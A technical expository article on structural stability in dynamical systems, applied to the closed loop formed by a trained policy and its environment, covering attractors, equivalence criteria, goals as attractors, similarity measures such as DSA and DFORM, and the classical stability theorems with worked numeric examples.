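# Structural stability of a trained policy's closed-loop behaviour under small weight changes

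## The policy and its environment as one dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that moves each state forward in time. The system is structurally stable if every small enough change to the rule preserves the overall pattern of motion, meaning the number and kinds of resting states and cycles, and the routes between them. The idea comes from the study of oscillators in physics and radio engineering, but it applies to any system with a fixed rule of motion.

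A trained policy becomes part of a dynamical system as soon as it runs. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what it observes, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Because the policy acts on the environment and the environment feeds back into the policy, the weights are part of the rule that determines how the system moves. Further training, fine-tuning or rounding the weights to fewer bits therefore changes this rule, usually by a little. Most of these changes look harmless, but occasionally a policy that used to steer to one place starts steering to another. Whether a smooth run of training can produce such a jump without passing through a bifurcation, a point where the pattern of motion itself changes, depends a good deal on how these terms are defined.

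### Closing the loop

Take a memoryless policy first. Write s for the state of the environment, w for the weights, π for the policy and f for the environment's response to an action. Then

next state = f(s, π(s; w)).

Once the weights are fixed, the right-hand side depends only on the state s, so it defines a dynamical system. We call this system, formed by the policy and the environment acting on each other, the closed loop. In continuous time, the same substitution gives ds/dt = f(s, π(s; w)). For now we assume that the policy and the environment are both deterministic and smooth.

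In the small example used throughout, the environment is a point on a line whose velocity equals the action, dx/dt = a. The policy is a = c + x − x³, with a single weight c, so the closed loop is dx/dt = c + x − x³.

A recurrent policy carries a memory, its hidden state, from step to step, so the environment's state alone doesn't determine what happens next. Two runs can pass through the same environment state with different hidden states and then diverge. The state of the combined system therefore has to include both. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one map to advance the pair (environment state, hidden state). At the end of an episode, the map resets the environment but leaves the hidden state unchanged, so tracking only the environment would miss whatever the hidden state carries into the next episode.

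The stability of the loop depends on the policy and the environment together, and it can differ from what either suggests alone. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, train a recurrent network of 100 units to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target. Suppose a simple memoryless policy pushes back against the mass's position with strength k. Each step then adds the velocity to the position and subtracts k times the position from the velocity. The 2×2 matrix for that step has eigenvalues 1 ± i√k, of size √(1+k), which exceeds 1 for every positive k, so the mass overshoots by more each time. Damping, which pushes back against the velocity, can fix this. With strength 0.25 on position and 1 on velocity, both eigenvalues equal 0.5 and the mass settles. The network in the experiment sees only position, so it has to estimate velocity in its hidden state.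 For the linear version of the network, Ger and Barak determine stability from the matrix that advances the state of the mass and the hidden state together.

### Two motions, one vocabulary

So far the weights have been fixed. Training is a different dynamical system, whose states are weight settings and whose rule is the learning algorithm. Joining successive weight settings with straight segments gives a curve, the training path. Each point on this path has its own closed loop.

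The dynamics of training and the dynamics of the closed loop are easy to confuse because the same terms are used for both. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses equilibria and basins of a policy-update rule. An equilibrium is a policy that the update leaves unchanged, and the two basins are intervals of starting policies on either side of a threshold. By contrast, *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) plots the attraction and repulsion of states in an environment called Scattered Blocks at training episodes 0, 750 and 1,200. Each plot is for one setting of the weights, and training changes the weights from one plot to the next.

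A steady training loss does not imply a stable closed loop. In Ger and Barak's runs, the training loss plateaued while the closed loop was still unstable, and the plateau ended when the dominant eigenvalues moved inside the unit circle. Short episodes help to hide this kind of instability. With k = 0.01 in the position-only policy above, the growth factor over a 50-step episode is only about 1.28, so a policy can get a decent score even if its closed loop would eventually send the mass far away.

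### Attractors, basins and saddles

An attractor is a set of states towards which all nearby trajectories of the closed loop converge. Its basin is the set of start states whose trajectories converge to it. In the running example with c = 0, dx/dt = x − x³ = x(1 − x)(1 + x), so the point is stationary at −1, 0 and +1. It moves towards −1 from any negative start and towards +1 from any positive start, so −1 and +1 are attractors whose basins are the negative and positive half-lines. The state 0 is in neither basin.

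Careful authors add conditions to this definition. *Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of lecture notes from Stony Brook University, also requires that the closed loop map the set onto itself and that trajectories starting close to the set stay close. It gives the example of a map on a circle under which every point ends up at 0, but points just past 0 first travel all the way round, so 0 fails the second condition. Some sets that meet these conditions are still too big, such as the whole interval from −1 to +1 in the running example. It is therefore common to require also that the set not break up into smaller pieces, for instance that some single trajectory come arbitrarily close to every part of it. In 1985 Milnor proposed requiring instead that the set attract a randomly chosen start with positive probability and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starts. These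 refinements can be set aside for isolated resting points such as −1 and +1.

In a grid world, one can list the basins completely. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this by looking up the action a greedy policy takes in each valid cell and the cell it leads to. There are finitely many cells, so a path that follows these transitions must eventually revisit one. Every start therefore ends at the goal, stuck at another cell, or in a cycle, and the basins partition the grid. A stuck cell on a grid counts as an attractor even if no other cell leads to it, whereas a fixed point on a continuous line counts only if nearby points converge to it.

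From here on, a policy's behavioural goal means the attractor or set of attractors that the closed loop reaches from the start states of interest. The term describes only where trajectories go. The Stony Brook notes include a footnote on this, prompted by biologists who objected that "attractor" implied a purpose or a hidden pull. The word does not imply either, and a policy can have a behavioural goal that neither its designer nor its reward function specified.

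The remaining resting state is at 0. A saddle is a resting state that trajectories approach along some directions and leave along others. A line has only one dimension, so strictly speaking 0 is a repeller. It is still convenient to call it the saddle, because it becomes one when the state gains a second coordinate that decays to zero. With dy/dt = −y as the second equation, trajectories approach (0, 0) along the y-axis and leave it along the x-axis. The y-axis is then the border between the two basins. Almost no trajectory ends at a saddle, but saddles matter to anyone studying a policy's goals because borders like this one determine where each start state leads.

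### The eigenvalue test

Close to a resting state, small deviations follow the linear part of the closed loop, the matrix of its first derivatives there. The eigenvalues of that matrix give the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. A resting state is hyperbolic when no direction is neutral:

| | Deviations shrink | Deviations grow | Not hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | real part below 0 | real part above 0 | some real part equal to 0 |
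| Discrete time | absolute value below 1 | absolute value above 1 | some absolute value equal to 1 |

In the running example, the matrix is a single number, 1 − 3x². It equals −2 at both attractors, so small deviations shrink like e^(−2t). It equals +1 at the saddle, so small deviations grow like e^t. Neither value is zero, so all three resting states are hyperbolic.

Simulating this policy in discrete time changes the eigenvalues. With time step Δ, the simplest scheme replaces x by x + Δ(x − x³), which has eigenvalues 1 − 2Δ at the attractors and 1 + Δ at the saddle. For Δ = 0.1 these are 0.8 and 1.1, and the test gives the same result as in continuous time. For Δ = 1 the eigenvalue at the attractors is −1, so they fail the test even though they pass it in continuous time, which is why the test has to be applied to the system that actually runs.

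In the same environment, the policy a = −x³ has an equilibrium at 0 that is not hyperbolic, because the derivative of −x³ is 0 there. The state still converges to 0 from every start, but its distance from 0 shrinks like 1/√t, whereas it would shrink exponentially near a hyperbolic attractor.

### Disturbed states and changed systems

Two questions about stability go by similar names. The first is whether a trajectory comes back after the state is disturbed. The theory of this goes back to Lyapunov's 1892 thesis, and *Structural stability* (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008) describes it as a theory about individual orbits. The second is whether the pattern of trajectories stays similar when the rule of motion changes. A change of weights raises the second question, and answering either one does not settle the other.

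The policy a = −x³ shows why. A point pushed away from 0 returns, so 0 is stable when the state is disturbed. But changing the policy slightly, to a = 0.0001x − x³, makes 0 a repeller and creates new attractors at −0.01 and +0.01. Whether a split that small matters depends on what counts as the same behaviour. The saddle of the running example is the opposite case. The smallest push sends the point away from 0, yet every slightly altered policy still has an unstable resting state nearby.

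Much of the evidence on trained networks concerns perturbed states. Li and colleagues trained recurrent policies on mazes and on video games from the Procgen suite, and found that after some adaptation their hidden states settled into closed loops. When the experimenters perturbed the environment state or the hidden state, the trajectory left its loop temporarily and then returned. Over 1,000 steps, nearby trajectories of the trained policies converged, while those of randomly initialised networks diverged. This is decent evidence of attracting cycles, but because the weights were held fixed, it leaves open whether slightly different weights would have the same cycles. Exponential attraction makes this plausible, since hyperbolic cycles survive small smooth changes to the dynamics.

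### Equivalence, structural stability and the bifurcation set

Saying that a pattern survives requires a definition of when two systems count as the same. Two systems are topologically equivalent when a continuous, invertible change of state coordinates, with a continuous inverse, maps the trajectories of one onto those of the other and preserves their direction. For example, a policy that drives a robot straight to a target and one that drives it there in a spiral are equivalent near the target, because rotating the plane around the target by the right angle at each distance turns straight paths into spirals. No such change of coordinates can turn a policy with one attractor into a policy with two, so those policies are not equivalent.

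In discrete time, the condition is that φ(F(s)) = G(φ(s)) for every s, where F and G are the two closed loops and φ is the change of coordinates. For example, suppose F halves x and G multiplies it by 0.8. The two are equivalent under the φ that keeps the sign of x and raises its size to the power ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. This φ is continuous but has no finite slope at 0. If φ and its inverse had to be smooth, φ would preserve the eigenvalues, so halving and multiplying by 0.8 would count as different behaviour, as would nearly every pair of neighbouring policies. Pugh and Peixoto note that under smooth equivalence, no invertible smooth map on a closed, bounded state space would be structurally stable.

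A closed loop is structurally stable when it is topologically equivalent to every system close enough to it in both its values and its first derivatives. The condition on derivatives is necessary. Adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to the running example changes the velocity by at most 0.01 anywhere, but it changes the slope by up to 100 in either direction and splits the one resting state near +1 into about thirty. This cannot happen if the change in slope must also be small. Suppose the velocity and its slope both change by less than 0.1 on the interval from −2 to +2. Wherever the original velocity is 0.1 or more in size, it keeps its sign. Where it is smaller, which happens only close to −1, 0 and +1, the slope is steep enough to keep its sign, so each of the three places still has exactly one resting state of the original kind. The directions of motion between them are also unchanged, and on a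 line topological equivalence requires nothing more. The running example at c = 0 is therefore structurally stable. Changing c to a small nonzero value gives a topologically equivalent system, but a large enough change in c does not.

Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced structural stability in 1937 for systems in the plane, in a short note without proofs. *From the history of the concept of structural stability* (Mukhin, 2021) explains that their motive was physical: nobody knows the equations of a real device exactly, so its predicted behaviour should survive small errors in them. They called such systems "rough". The term "structural stability" dates from a 1949 English translation directed by Solomon Lefschetz.

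People have since used the term more loosely. The *Rough system* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that it is also used when only some property of a system survives small changes, and recommends naming the property in that case. This is good advice for policies, because often the only property of interest is where the trajectories end up.

A weight vector is in the bifurcation set if there are weight vectors arbitrarily close to it whose closed loop is not topologically equivalent to its own. For example, with the linear policy a = wx in the same environment, every nonzero state moves toward 0 when w is negative, stays fixed when w = 0, and moves away from 0 when w is positive. The bifurcation set therefore contains only w = 0, since the behaviour changes type only there.

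If the closed loop and its first derivatives vary continuously with the weights, a structurally stable closed loop cannot lie in the bifurcation set. But a closed loop outside the bifurcation set need not be structurally stable, because structural stability concerns every small change to the rule, and the weights can produce only some of them. For example, the policy a = −wx³ has a single attractor at 0 for every w near 1, so w = 1 is outside the bifurcation set. The closed loop is still not structurally stable, because a small extra term in x, which no weight in this policy can produce, would split the attractor as before. Pugh and Peixoto give a geometric example in which steady rotation of a sphere is structurally stable among flows that preserve area, but not among flows in general. A policy can therefore keep the same qualitative behaviour under all small changes to its weights, yet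 lose it after a slight change in the environment or the addition of a layer that supplies the missing term.

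## Deciding what counts as the same behaviour

Topological equivalence can be both too strict and too lenient for the same policy. Under this criterion, the change from a = −x³ to a = 0.0001x − x³ counts as a change of behaviour, although the two new attractors are only 0.02 apart. The criterion also does not depend on where an attractor lies, so a robot that now settles at the wrong end of a building would still count as behaving the same way. Anyone comparing two policies therefore has to choose a criterion first.

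### Criteria from strict to loose

Conjugacy is the strictest criterion considered here. It requires the same kind of change of coordinates φ as topological equivalence, but φ must also preserve timing. For every time t, running the first loop for t and then applying φ must give the same state as applying φ and then running the second loop for t. Every cycle therefore keeps its period, so a loop in which a robot patrols a corridor in 60 seconds is not conjugate to one in which the patrol takes 61.

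Orbital equivalence ignores timing, so the two patrols are equivalent however long their laps take. In continuous time, this is the same as topological equivalence. In discrete time, steps cannot be stretched or shrunk, so topological equivalence is just conjugacy and timing matters again. If a simulator advances both patrols in steps of 0.1 seconds, one robot covers 1/600 of a lap per step and the other 1/610. Conjugacy preserves that fraction, so the simulated patrols are not equivalent even though the continuous ones are.

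If the path the state takes does not matter, we can compare only the recurrent set, which consists of the resting states, the cycles and any other states near which trajectories keep returning. φ then has to match only those states and the motion on them. For isolated resting states, this checks only that their numbers are equal, so it makes sense to also require that attractors match attractors and saddles match saddles. Even with this requirement, the criterion ignores how trajectories connect these states. Suppose a floor has four attractors and three saddles, with each saddle on the border between two basins. The four basins might lie in a row, or three of them might each border only the fourth. The recurrent sets of the two layouts match, but a robot pushed across a border can end up in different places.

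A Morse graph records those routes. It has one node for each recurrent region and an arrow wherever some trajectory leads from one region to another, so it distinguishes the row of basins from the other layout. However, it omits the detail inside each region. At a resolution of 0.05, the attractors at −0.01 and +0.01 fall into a single node, so the graph doesn't show the split of a = −x³. Neither of the last two criteria is therefore stricter than the other, since each keeps information that the other drops.

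Under the loosest criterion, the behaviour is the same if one trapping region around the target survives. In the running example dx/dt = c + x − x³, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is a trapping region at c = 0, because the velocities at its left and right ends, 0.375 and −1.875, both point inwards. At c = 0.5 the attractor near −1 has disappeared together with the saddle, so the closed loop is no longer equivalent to the original. But the velocities at the two ends, now 0.875 and −1.375, still point inwards, so a point in the interval still cannot leave it.

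| Criterion | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy | Kinds of attractor, routes, periods of cycles | Location, distances, exact rates of approach |
| Orbital equivalence | Kinds of attractor, routes | The same, and also timing |
| Equivalence on the recurrent set | Resting states, cycles and the motion on them | Routes between them, basins |
| Same Morse graph | Recurrent regions and the routes between them | Detail inside each region, exact basins |
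| One surviving trapping region | Confinement to a known place | Everything outside the region, and the pattern inside it |

### When location matters

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at 2 metres and a staircase at 9 metres. One policy gives dx/dt = 2 − x, so the robot settles at the charger. Another gives dx/dt = 9 − x, so it settles at the stairs. The shift φ(x) = x + 7 maps the first closed loop onto the second with the same timing, so the two are conjugate. The eigenvalue is also −1 in both. A stricter criterion of the same type would not separate the two policies, because φ could still move the resting point. Of the five criteria, only the trapping region refers to a fixed place from the start.

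The remedy is to label the regions that matter, in the building's coordinates, and to require φ to map each labelled region onto itself. A simpler version drops φ and requires the attractor reached from the labelled start states to lie inside the labelled target region. The start states need labels because equivalent closed loops can take the same start state to different attractors. In the running example, c = 0.2 and c = −0.2 give equivalent closed loops, since flipping the sign of x turns one into the other, but a point that starts at 0 ends near +1.09 in the first and near −1.09 in the second.

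A labelled criterion can fail even when the pattern of motion does not change. For example, if the target region is everything within 0.1 of +1, the criterion fails at c = 0.25. The closed loop is still equivalent to the one at c = 0, but its attractor has moved to about 1.107, which is outside the region.

### Goals as attractors

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a fuller account of goals as attractors. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not separate an agent from the thing it acts on. For example, a closed building site, including its builders, is one system, and if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day.

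Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through a run, the program still finds √2 as long as the new estimate is in the basin of attraction. That basin does not include every number, although Flint allows any starting number. An estimate of −1 converges to −√2, and with the essay's step size of 0.001, an estimate above about 22.4 overshoots by more at every step and diverges.

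Flint's essay treats a robot's memory as part of the state, so changing its code counts as a disturbance. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny disturbance can give it a new set of targets. For a trained policy, changing the weights produces a different closed loop, and retargetability concerns how far the weights must move before the behavioural goal changes.

Readers objected that the definition of "behavioural goal" is too broad, since a metal bar that evens out its temperature would qualify. This breadth is not a problem if the term only describes where trajectories go. Another critic argued that an agent must be able to steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, and the attractor of a single closed loop can't show that. Comparing the closed loops of one policy across several environments partly answers this objection.

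A more damaging objection is that some tasks seem to have no attractor. One commenter gave the example of a program that minimises a function by solving an equation in one pass, so nothing converges over time. A robot that delivers one parcel and then ends its episode is similar. One can add a "finished" state that the closed loop never leaves, but if there is a time limit, every run reaches that state, including the failed ones. Reaching the attractor then shows whether the robot succeeded only if "delivered" and "timed out" are separate states.

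Maintenance tasks are easier. A satellite that uses its thrusters to hold an orbit has a cycle as its attractor. If outside disturbances never stop, the state never settles exactly, and the goal is better described as a region that the state cannot leave. Travelling as fast as possible is harder, because there is no destination. Flint conceded this, but was wary of replacing the target set with a ranking of states, because some ranking would fit almost any system. Defining the state differently sometimes helps. For example, if air resistance limits a vehicle's speed, the speed converges even though the position does not.

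For a conditional goal, such as going to whichever room the user names, Flint suggested using a function from goals to systems. In practice, this means analysing a separate closed loop for each fixed instruction. The instruction can also be included in the state, but if it can vary continuously and never changes during a run, it adds a neutral direction. Every resting state then fails the hyperbolicity test, regardless of how well the policy works.

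Some goals also change through the system's own dynamics. In *Goals as dynamical attractors*, a preprint on how people pursue goals, Aenugu proposes a circuit in which the current goal reinforces itself and suppresses its rivals, while slower signals that track progress and context allow a switch. The current goal behaves like an attractor over short times, but the state can leave it as the slow signals change, so it need not be an attractor of the whole system. Such a goal can therefore be described as an attractor only for a stated timescale.

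### Dropout as a test of structural stability

Bricman (2022), in *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, applies structural stability directly to trained models, asking whether slight changes to a model's parameters lead to qualitatively different behaviour. His examples of such changes are dropout, which disables a random share of a network's units during training, and DropConnect, which does the same to its connections. According to Bricman, performance usually falls only a little, and training gradually moves the model towards parameters that tolerate the disruption.

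This is a reasonable test of robustness, but it doesn't measure structural stability as formally defined. A score can stay almost the same while the pattern of motion changes. If every episode of the running example starts at x = 0.9, the policies with c = 0.38 and c = 0.39 end in nearly the same place and score nearly the same, even though the first closed loop has two attractors and the second has one. The score can also fall while the pattern stays the same, as when the attractor drifts to 1.107 and misses its target.

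Disabling 30% of a network's units is not a small change, so structural stability doesn't require a model to survive it. But random masks cover only some of the possible changes, whereas the definition covers every small one. Bricman's informal version, in which slight changes to a system should not radically alter the states it converges to, is closer to the survival of a behavioural goal than to topological equivalence.

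He also points out that comparing two models on sampled inputs can miss a rare input where they disagree sharply. He tentatively suggests searching for the input where they disagree most.

### Comparing learned dynamics from data

In a high-dimensional closed loop, nobody can find φ by inspection. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), avoids looking for φ directly and works from recorded trajectories. It joins each observation to several earlier ones, and then fits a matrix A that predicts the next such combined observation from the current one. For two systems with matrices A₁ and A₂, the distance is the smallest value of

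‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

over all rotations and reflections C. The method relies on the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of a system change over time. This operator is linear even when the system is not, and A approximates it.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. The networks differed in architecture, but all had eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. A classifier using DSA distances barely beat chance at telling the architectures apart, while one using the shapes of the trajectories told them apart easily. In another test, three kinds of noisy network had indistinguishable average trajectories but different dynamics: two attractors, a line of resting states, or a single stable point. DSA separated them almost perfectly. When the experimenters turned a line of resting states into a ring, the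 DSA distance from the original, measured on an angular scale from 0 to π, stayed near 0 until the ring was nearly closed and then jumped to almost π/2.

These results suggest that DSA responds to the pattern of motion, but a small distance does not establish conjugacy. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that a match under rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. Godara and colleagues rewrote simple contracting maps in distorted coordinates, which leaves the dynamics conjugate by construction. The DSA distance, scaled for matrix size, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the distortion grew. The distance from their own method, which allows only alignments that come from a change of state coordinates, stayed below about 0.08, although they had given the method a family of coordinate changes that contained the right one. They also construct two systems that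 have equivalent Koopman operators but cannot be conjugate, because they have different numbers of periodic points.

DSA can also be too strict, treating equivalent maps as different. In the earlier example, one map halves x and the other multiplies it by 0.8. If DSA is fitted directly to x, their matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.8, and no rotation or reflection brings these closer than 0.3. DSA in this form is sensitive to how fast x approaches 0, which doesn't affect topological equivalence here.

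DSA can class similar systems as different when different inputs drive them, a problem that its extension, *InputDSA*, addresses. If an analyst records only a policy's hidden state, the environment acts as such an input. Recording the environment's state as well makes the environment part of the system being compared.

Diffeomorphic vector field alignment (DFORM) trains a neural network to find φ, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that makes the velocities of one system point in the same directions as those of the other (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*). The score is the average cosine of the angle between the two velocities. DFORM computes it for the mapping each way between the systems and keeps the lower value, so 1 means perfect alignment. By default the score ignores speed, which makes it a graded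 version of orbital equivalence. DFORM needs the velocity at any sampled state, so it suits a policy whose closed loop one can evaluate anywhere.

For two versions of a standard oscillator with differently shaped cycles, the alignment from one to the other reached 0.904 with a linear change of coordinates and 0.971 with a nonlinear one. Among 16-dimensional linear systems, pairs with the same number of growing directions generally scored above 0.8, and scores fell as the difference in that number grew. In an 18-dimensional system, the method also recovered a saddle cycle, which simulation alone would almost never find.

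The most relevant test for policies used five systems near a bifurcation. Two had one stable point, two had two stable points and a saddle, and the fifth, intermediate between these pairs, had a line of resting states. Scores were almost perfect within each pair and much lower between the pairs. The fifth system scored as fairly similar to both pairs, even though it is structurally unstable and a slight change can turn it into either kind. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the score tracks functional similarity, which fits the conclusion of their earlier paper *DFORM* (2024) that networks trained on a task can function alike despite having different attractors. It also means that a high score does not rule out a bifurcation. DFORM also allows φ to include any shift, so it would give the charger policy and the stairs policy a perfect score. None of these tests of DSA or DFORM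 compared policies acting in an environment, so their thresholds may not apply there.

### Choosing a criterion

Godara and colleagues advise matching the measure to the kind of equivalence a claim requires. For policies, a workable rule is to write down what would count as a failure and then choose the loosest criterion that rules out every failing policy.

If failure means leaving the charger, a labelled trapping region is enough, provided the start states lie inside it or can be shown to lead into it. If failure means that a push could send the robot somewhere new, the comparison needs a Morse graph with labelled regions, at a resolution finer than the smallest difference that matters. The recurrent set is enough if a new resting state or cycle matters but the routes don't. A claim that training has passed through a bifurcation needs topological equivalence, since that is how the bifurcation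 set is defined. If the robot must arrive by a deadline, the comparison needs a conjugacy φ that leaves the start states and the target region in place, or the arrival time can be measured directly.

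## Checking whether structural stability holds

The definition of structural stability refers to every small change in the closed loop, and nobody can test them all. Between 1937 and 1997, mathematicians found conditions that one can check using only the unchanged closed loop. Roughly, everything recurrent must be hyperbolic, and the routes between the recurrent parts must withstand small changes. Proofs came first for systems with two state variables, then for particular classes of systems, some chaotic, with any number of state variables, and finally for the general case.

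### Two state variables

In their 1937 note, Andronov and Pontryagin considered systems on a disc where trajectories cross the boundary only inwards. They announced that such a system is structurally stable exactly when every resting state and cycle is hyperbolic and no trajectory runs from a saddle to a saddle. For a cycle, the eigenvalue test applies to the first-return map, which takes each point on a short line across the cycle to the point where its trajectory crosses the line again after one lap. The cycle is hyperbolic when the slope of this map at the cycle differs from 1 in absolute value.

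The first published proof, from 1952, contained mistakes, which Pugh and Peixoto say led to a new proof in 1959. In 1962 Maurício Peixoto extended the criterion to closed surfaces, where it must also exclude any other recurrence, such as a trajectory that winds around a torus forever without closing up. He also showed that on any orientable surface, such as the sphere or the torus, an arbitrarily small change can make any system structurally stable.

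Saddle connections are easy to overlook because the eigenvalues don't reveal them. Suppose the environment is a point in the plane whose velocity equals the action, and a policy with one weight w gives

dx/dt = x² − 1, dy/dt = w − 2xy.

The system has saddles at (1, w/2) and (−1, −w/2), both with eigenvalues 2 and −2 for every w. At w = 0, a trajectory runs along the x-axis from the right-hand saddle to the left-hand one. When w is nonzero, (x² − 1)y − wx is constant along each trajectory, so the trajectory leaving the right-hand saddle follows y = w/(x + 1) and the one entering the left-hand saddle follows y = w/(x − 1). At x = 0 their heights are w and −w, so they don't meet, however small w is. The departing trajectory turns upwards if w is positive and downwards if w is negative. If there is one attractor further up and another further down, the sign of w determines which one this trajectory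 reaches.

### Any number of state variables

With more state variables, we describe routes more generally, using stable and unstable manifolds. The stable manifold of a resting state p, written Wˢ(p), is the set of states whose trajectories converge to p. The unstable manifold, Wᵘ(p), is the set of states whose trajectories converge to p when run backwards. If p is hyperbolic, both are smooth curves or surfaces. Wˢ(p) has as many dimensions as p has shrinking directions, and Wᵘ(p) has as many as p has growing directions. Cycles have stable and unstable manifolds too.

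A state s is non-wandering if trajectories starting near it can return near it. In symbols, for every neighbourhood U of s there is some n ≥ 1 for which Fⁿ(U) overlaps U, where F is the map that advances the closed loop by one step. We write Ω for the set of non-wandering states. A Morse-Smale system satisfies three conditions:

- Ω consists of finitely many resting states and cycles.
- Each of them is hyperbolic.
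- Wherever Wᵘ(p) meets Wˢ(q), at a state s say, the two cross transversally, so their tangent directions at s together span the whole state space: T_s Wᵘ(p) + T_s Wˢ(q) = T_s M.

Here M is the state space and T_s denotes the directions tangent to a set at s. The saddle connection in the plane fails this condition because both manifolds run along the same curve, so their tangent directions span only one of the plane's two dimensions.

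In continuous time, transversality implies that every route between resting states leads to a state with fewer growing directions. This rules out saddle-to-saddle routes in the plane, where each saddle has one growing direction. With three state variables, a route from a saddle with two growing directions to a saddle with one can survive small changes, because the first saddle's unstable manifold and the second's stable manifold are both surfaces, which can cross along a curve. In discrete time, the manifolds of two saddles in the plane may cross at isolated points, as long as they are not tangent there.

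When Stephen Smale wrote *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967), Jacob Palis had proved that Morse–Smale systems are structurally stable in dimension two, but the general case was still open. Palis and Smale proved it in every dimension in 1970.

One of Smale's examples, which resembles a floor plan with three destinations, is a disc that contracts into itself and contains three attractors and two saddles. Smale represents the system by a diagram of its resting states and the routes between them, which is essentially a Morse graph. The diagram stays the same under small changes to the system if, whenever Wᵘ(p) and Wˢ(q) meet, at least one of their crossings is transversal. This condition is weaker than transversality, which requires every crossing to be transversal, so a policy can fail to be structurally stable and still keep the same routes between its resting states.

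### The full characterisation

A structurally stable system can have infinitely many cycles. The standard example is a map on pairs of angles, measured in fractions of a turn, that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y). Its matrix has eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38, so deviations grow in one direction and shrink in another at every state. The map has cycles arbitrarily close to every state, but small changes to it preserve the whole pattern of trajectories.

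To cover such cases, Smale replaced the finite list of hyperbolic states with a hyperbolic set. This is a compact set Λ that F maps onto itself, where the directions at every state split into a shrinking part Eˢ and a growing part Eᵘ. The map must carry these parts along with it, and there must be constants C > 0 and λ < 1 such that, for all n ≥ 0,

‖DFⁿ v‖ ≤ C λⁿ ‖v‖ for v in Eˢ, and ‖DF⁻ⁿ v‖ ≤ C λⁿ ‖v‖ for v in Eᵘ.

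The same C and λ have to work for the whole set. An infinite family of cycles can fail this condition even if each cycle is hyperbolic, because their contraction or expansion rates might come arbitrarily close to neutral.

On a compact state space M without boundary, a smooth map with a smooth inverse is structurally stable if and only if it satisfies Axiom A and strong transversality. Under Axiom A, Ω must be hyperbolic and every state in Ω must have cycles arbitrarily close to it. Strong transversality requires T_s Wˢ(s) + T_s Wᵘ(s) = T_s M at every state s. Here Wˢ(s) is the set of states whose futures converge to the future of s, and Wᵘ(s) is the set of states whose pasts converge to the past of s.

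Joel Robbin proved in 1971 that the conditions are sufficient for maps with continuous second derivatives, and Clark Robinson extended this to maps with continuous first derivatives in 1976. Ricardo Mañé proved the missing part of the converse, that structural stability implies Axiom A, in *A proof of the C1 stability conjecture* (1987). Shuhei Hayashi proved the converse for continuous time in *Connecting invariant manifolds* (1997). Hayashi's *Correction to Connecting invariant manifolds* (1999) repaired a gap in the part of that paper on a weaker form of stability.

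That weaker form, Ω-stability, requires only the motion on the recurrent set Ω to match. It holds exactly when the system satisfies Axiom A and has no cycle, meaning no chain of routes that leaves one piece of Ω and returns to it through others. The example with two saddles in the plane is Ω-stable at w = 0 but not structurally stable. The route from right to left breaks when w moves away from 0, but both saddles survive, and there was never a route back to complete a cycle.

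The converse, Mañé's theorem, concerns changes that are small in value and first derivative. If a change must also be small in its second derivatives, fewer changes count, and a system might remain stable under all of them without satisfying Axiom A. Thirty years later, Pierre Berger's *Lectures on Structural Stability in Dynamics* (2017) still described this question as wide open. A system that meets the conditions is therefore structurally stable, but failing them rules out structural stability only when closeness is measured by values and first derivatives.

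### Why the conditions suffice

The proof begins with a single resting state. At weights w₀, a resting state s₀ solves F(s; w₀) = s₀ at s = s₀. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of the derivative matrix DF, the implicit function theorem gives exactly one resting state near s₀ for every nearby w, and it moves smoothly with the weights:

ds/dw = (I − DF)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w.

In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that 0 is not an eigenvalue. In the running example dx/dt = c + x − x³, the formula becomes dx/dc = 1/(3x² − 1), which is 1/2 at the attractor x = 1 and −1 at the repeller x = 0. For c = 0.2, it predicts an attractor at 1.1 and a repeller at −0.2, and the true positions are about 1.088 and −0.209.

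Hyperbolicity excludes every eigenvalue on the border between shrinking and growing, not only the eigenvalue 1, because a resting state can persist and still change type. Small enough weight changes move no eigenvalue to that border, so the type stays the same. The Hartman-Grobman theorem gives a continuous change of coordinates that turns the closed loop near a hyperbolic resting state into its linear part. In continuous time, two linear systems without neutral directions are equivalent if they have the same numbers of growing and shrinking directions. The old and new closed loops are therefore equivalent near the resting state.

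For an infinite hyperbolic set, the unknown is the whole change of coordinates φ. Jürgen Moser's proof, which Berger presents, treats the condition φ = G∘φ∘F⁻¹ as one equation for φ, with F the old closed loop and G the new one, and applies the implicit function theorem again. To solve the linear version, one adds up the errors that the change from F to G causes at each step, using past errors along shrinking directions and future errors along growing ones. Both sums converge like a geometric series. If deviations are multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the total is at most 10 times the error in one step, but at 0.999 it can be 1,000 times. For example, adding 0.001 to the map F(x) = 0.999x moves its resting state from 0 to 1.

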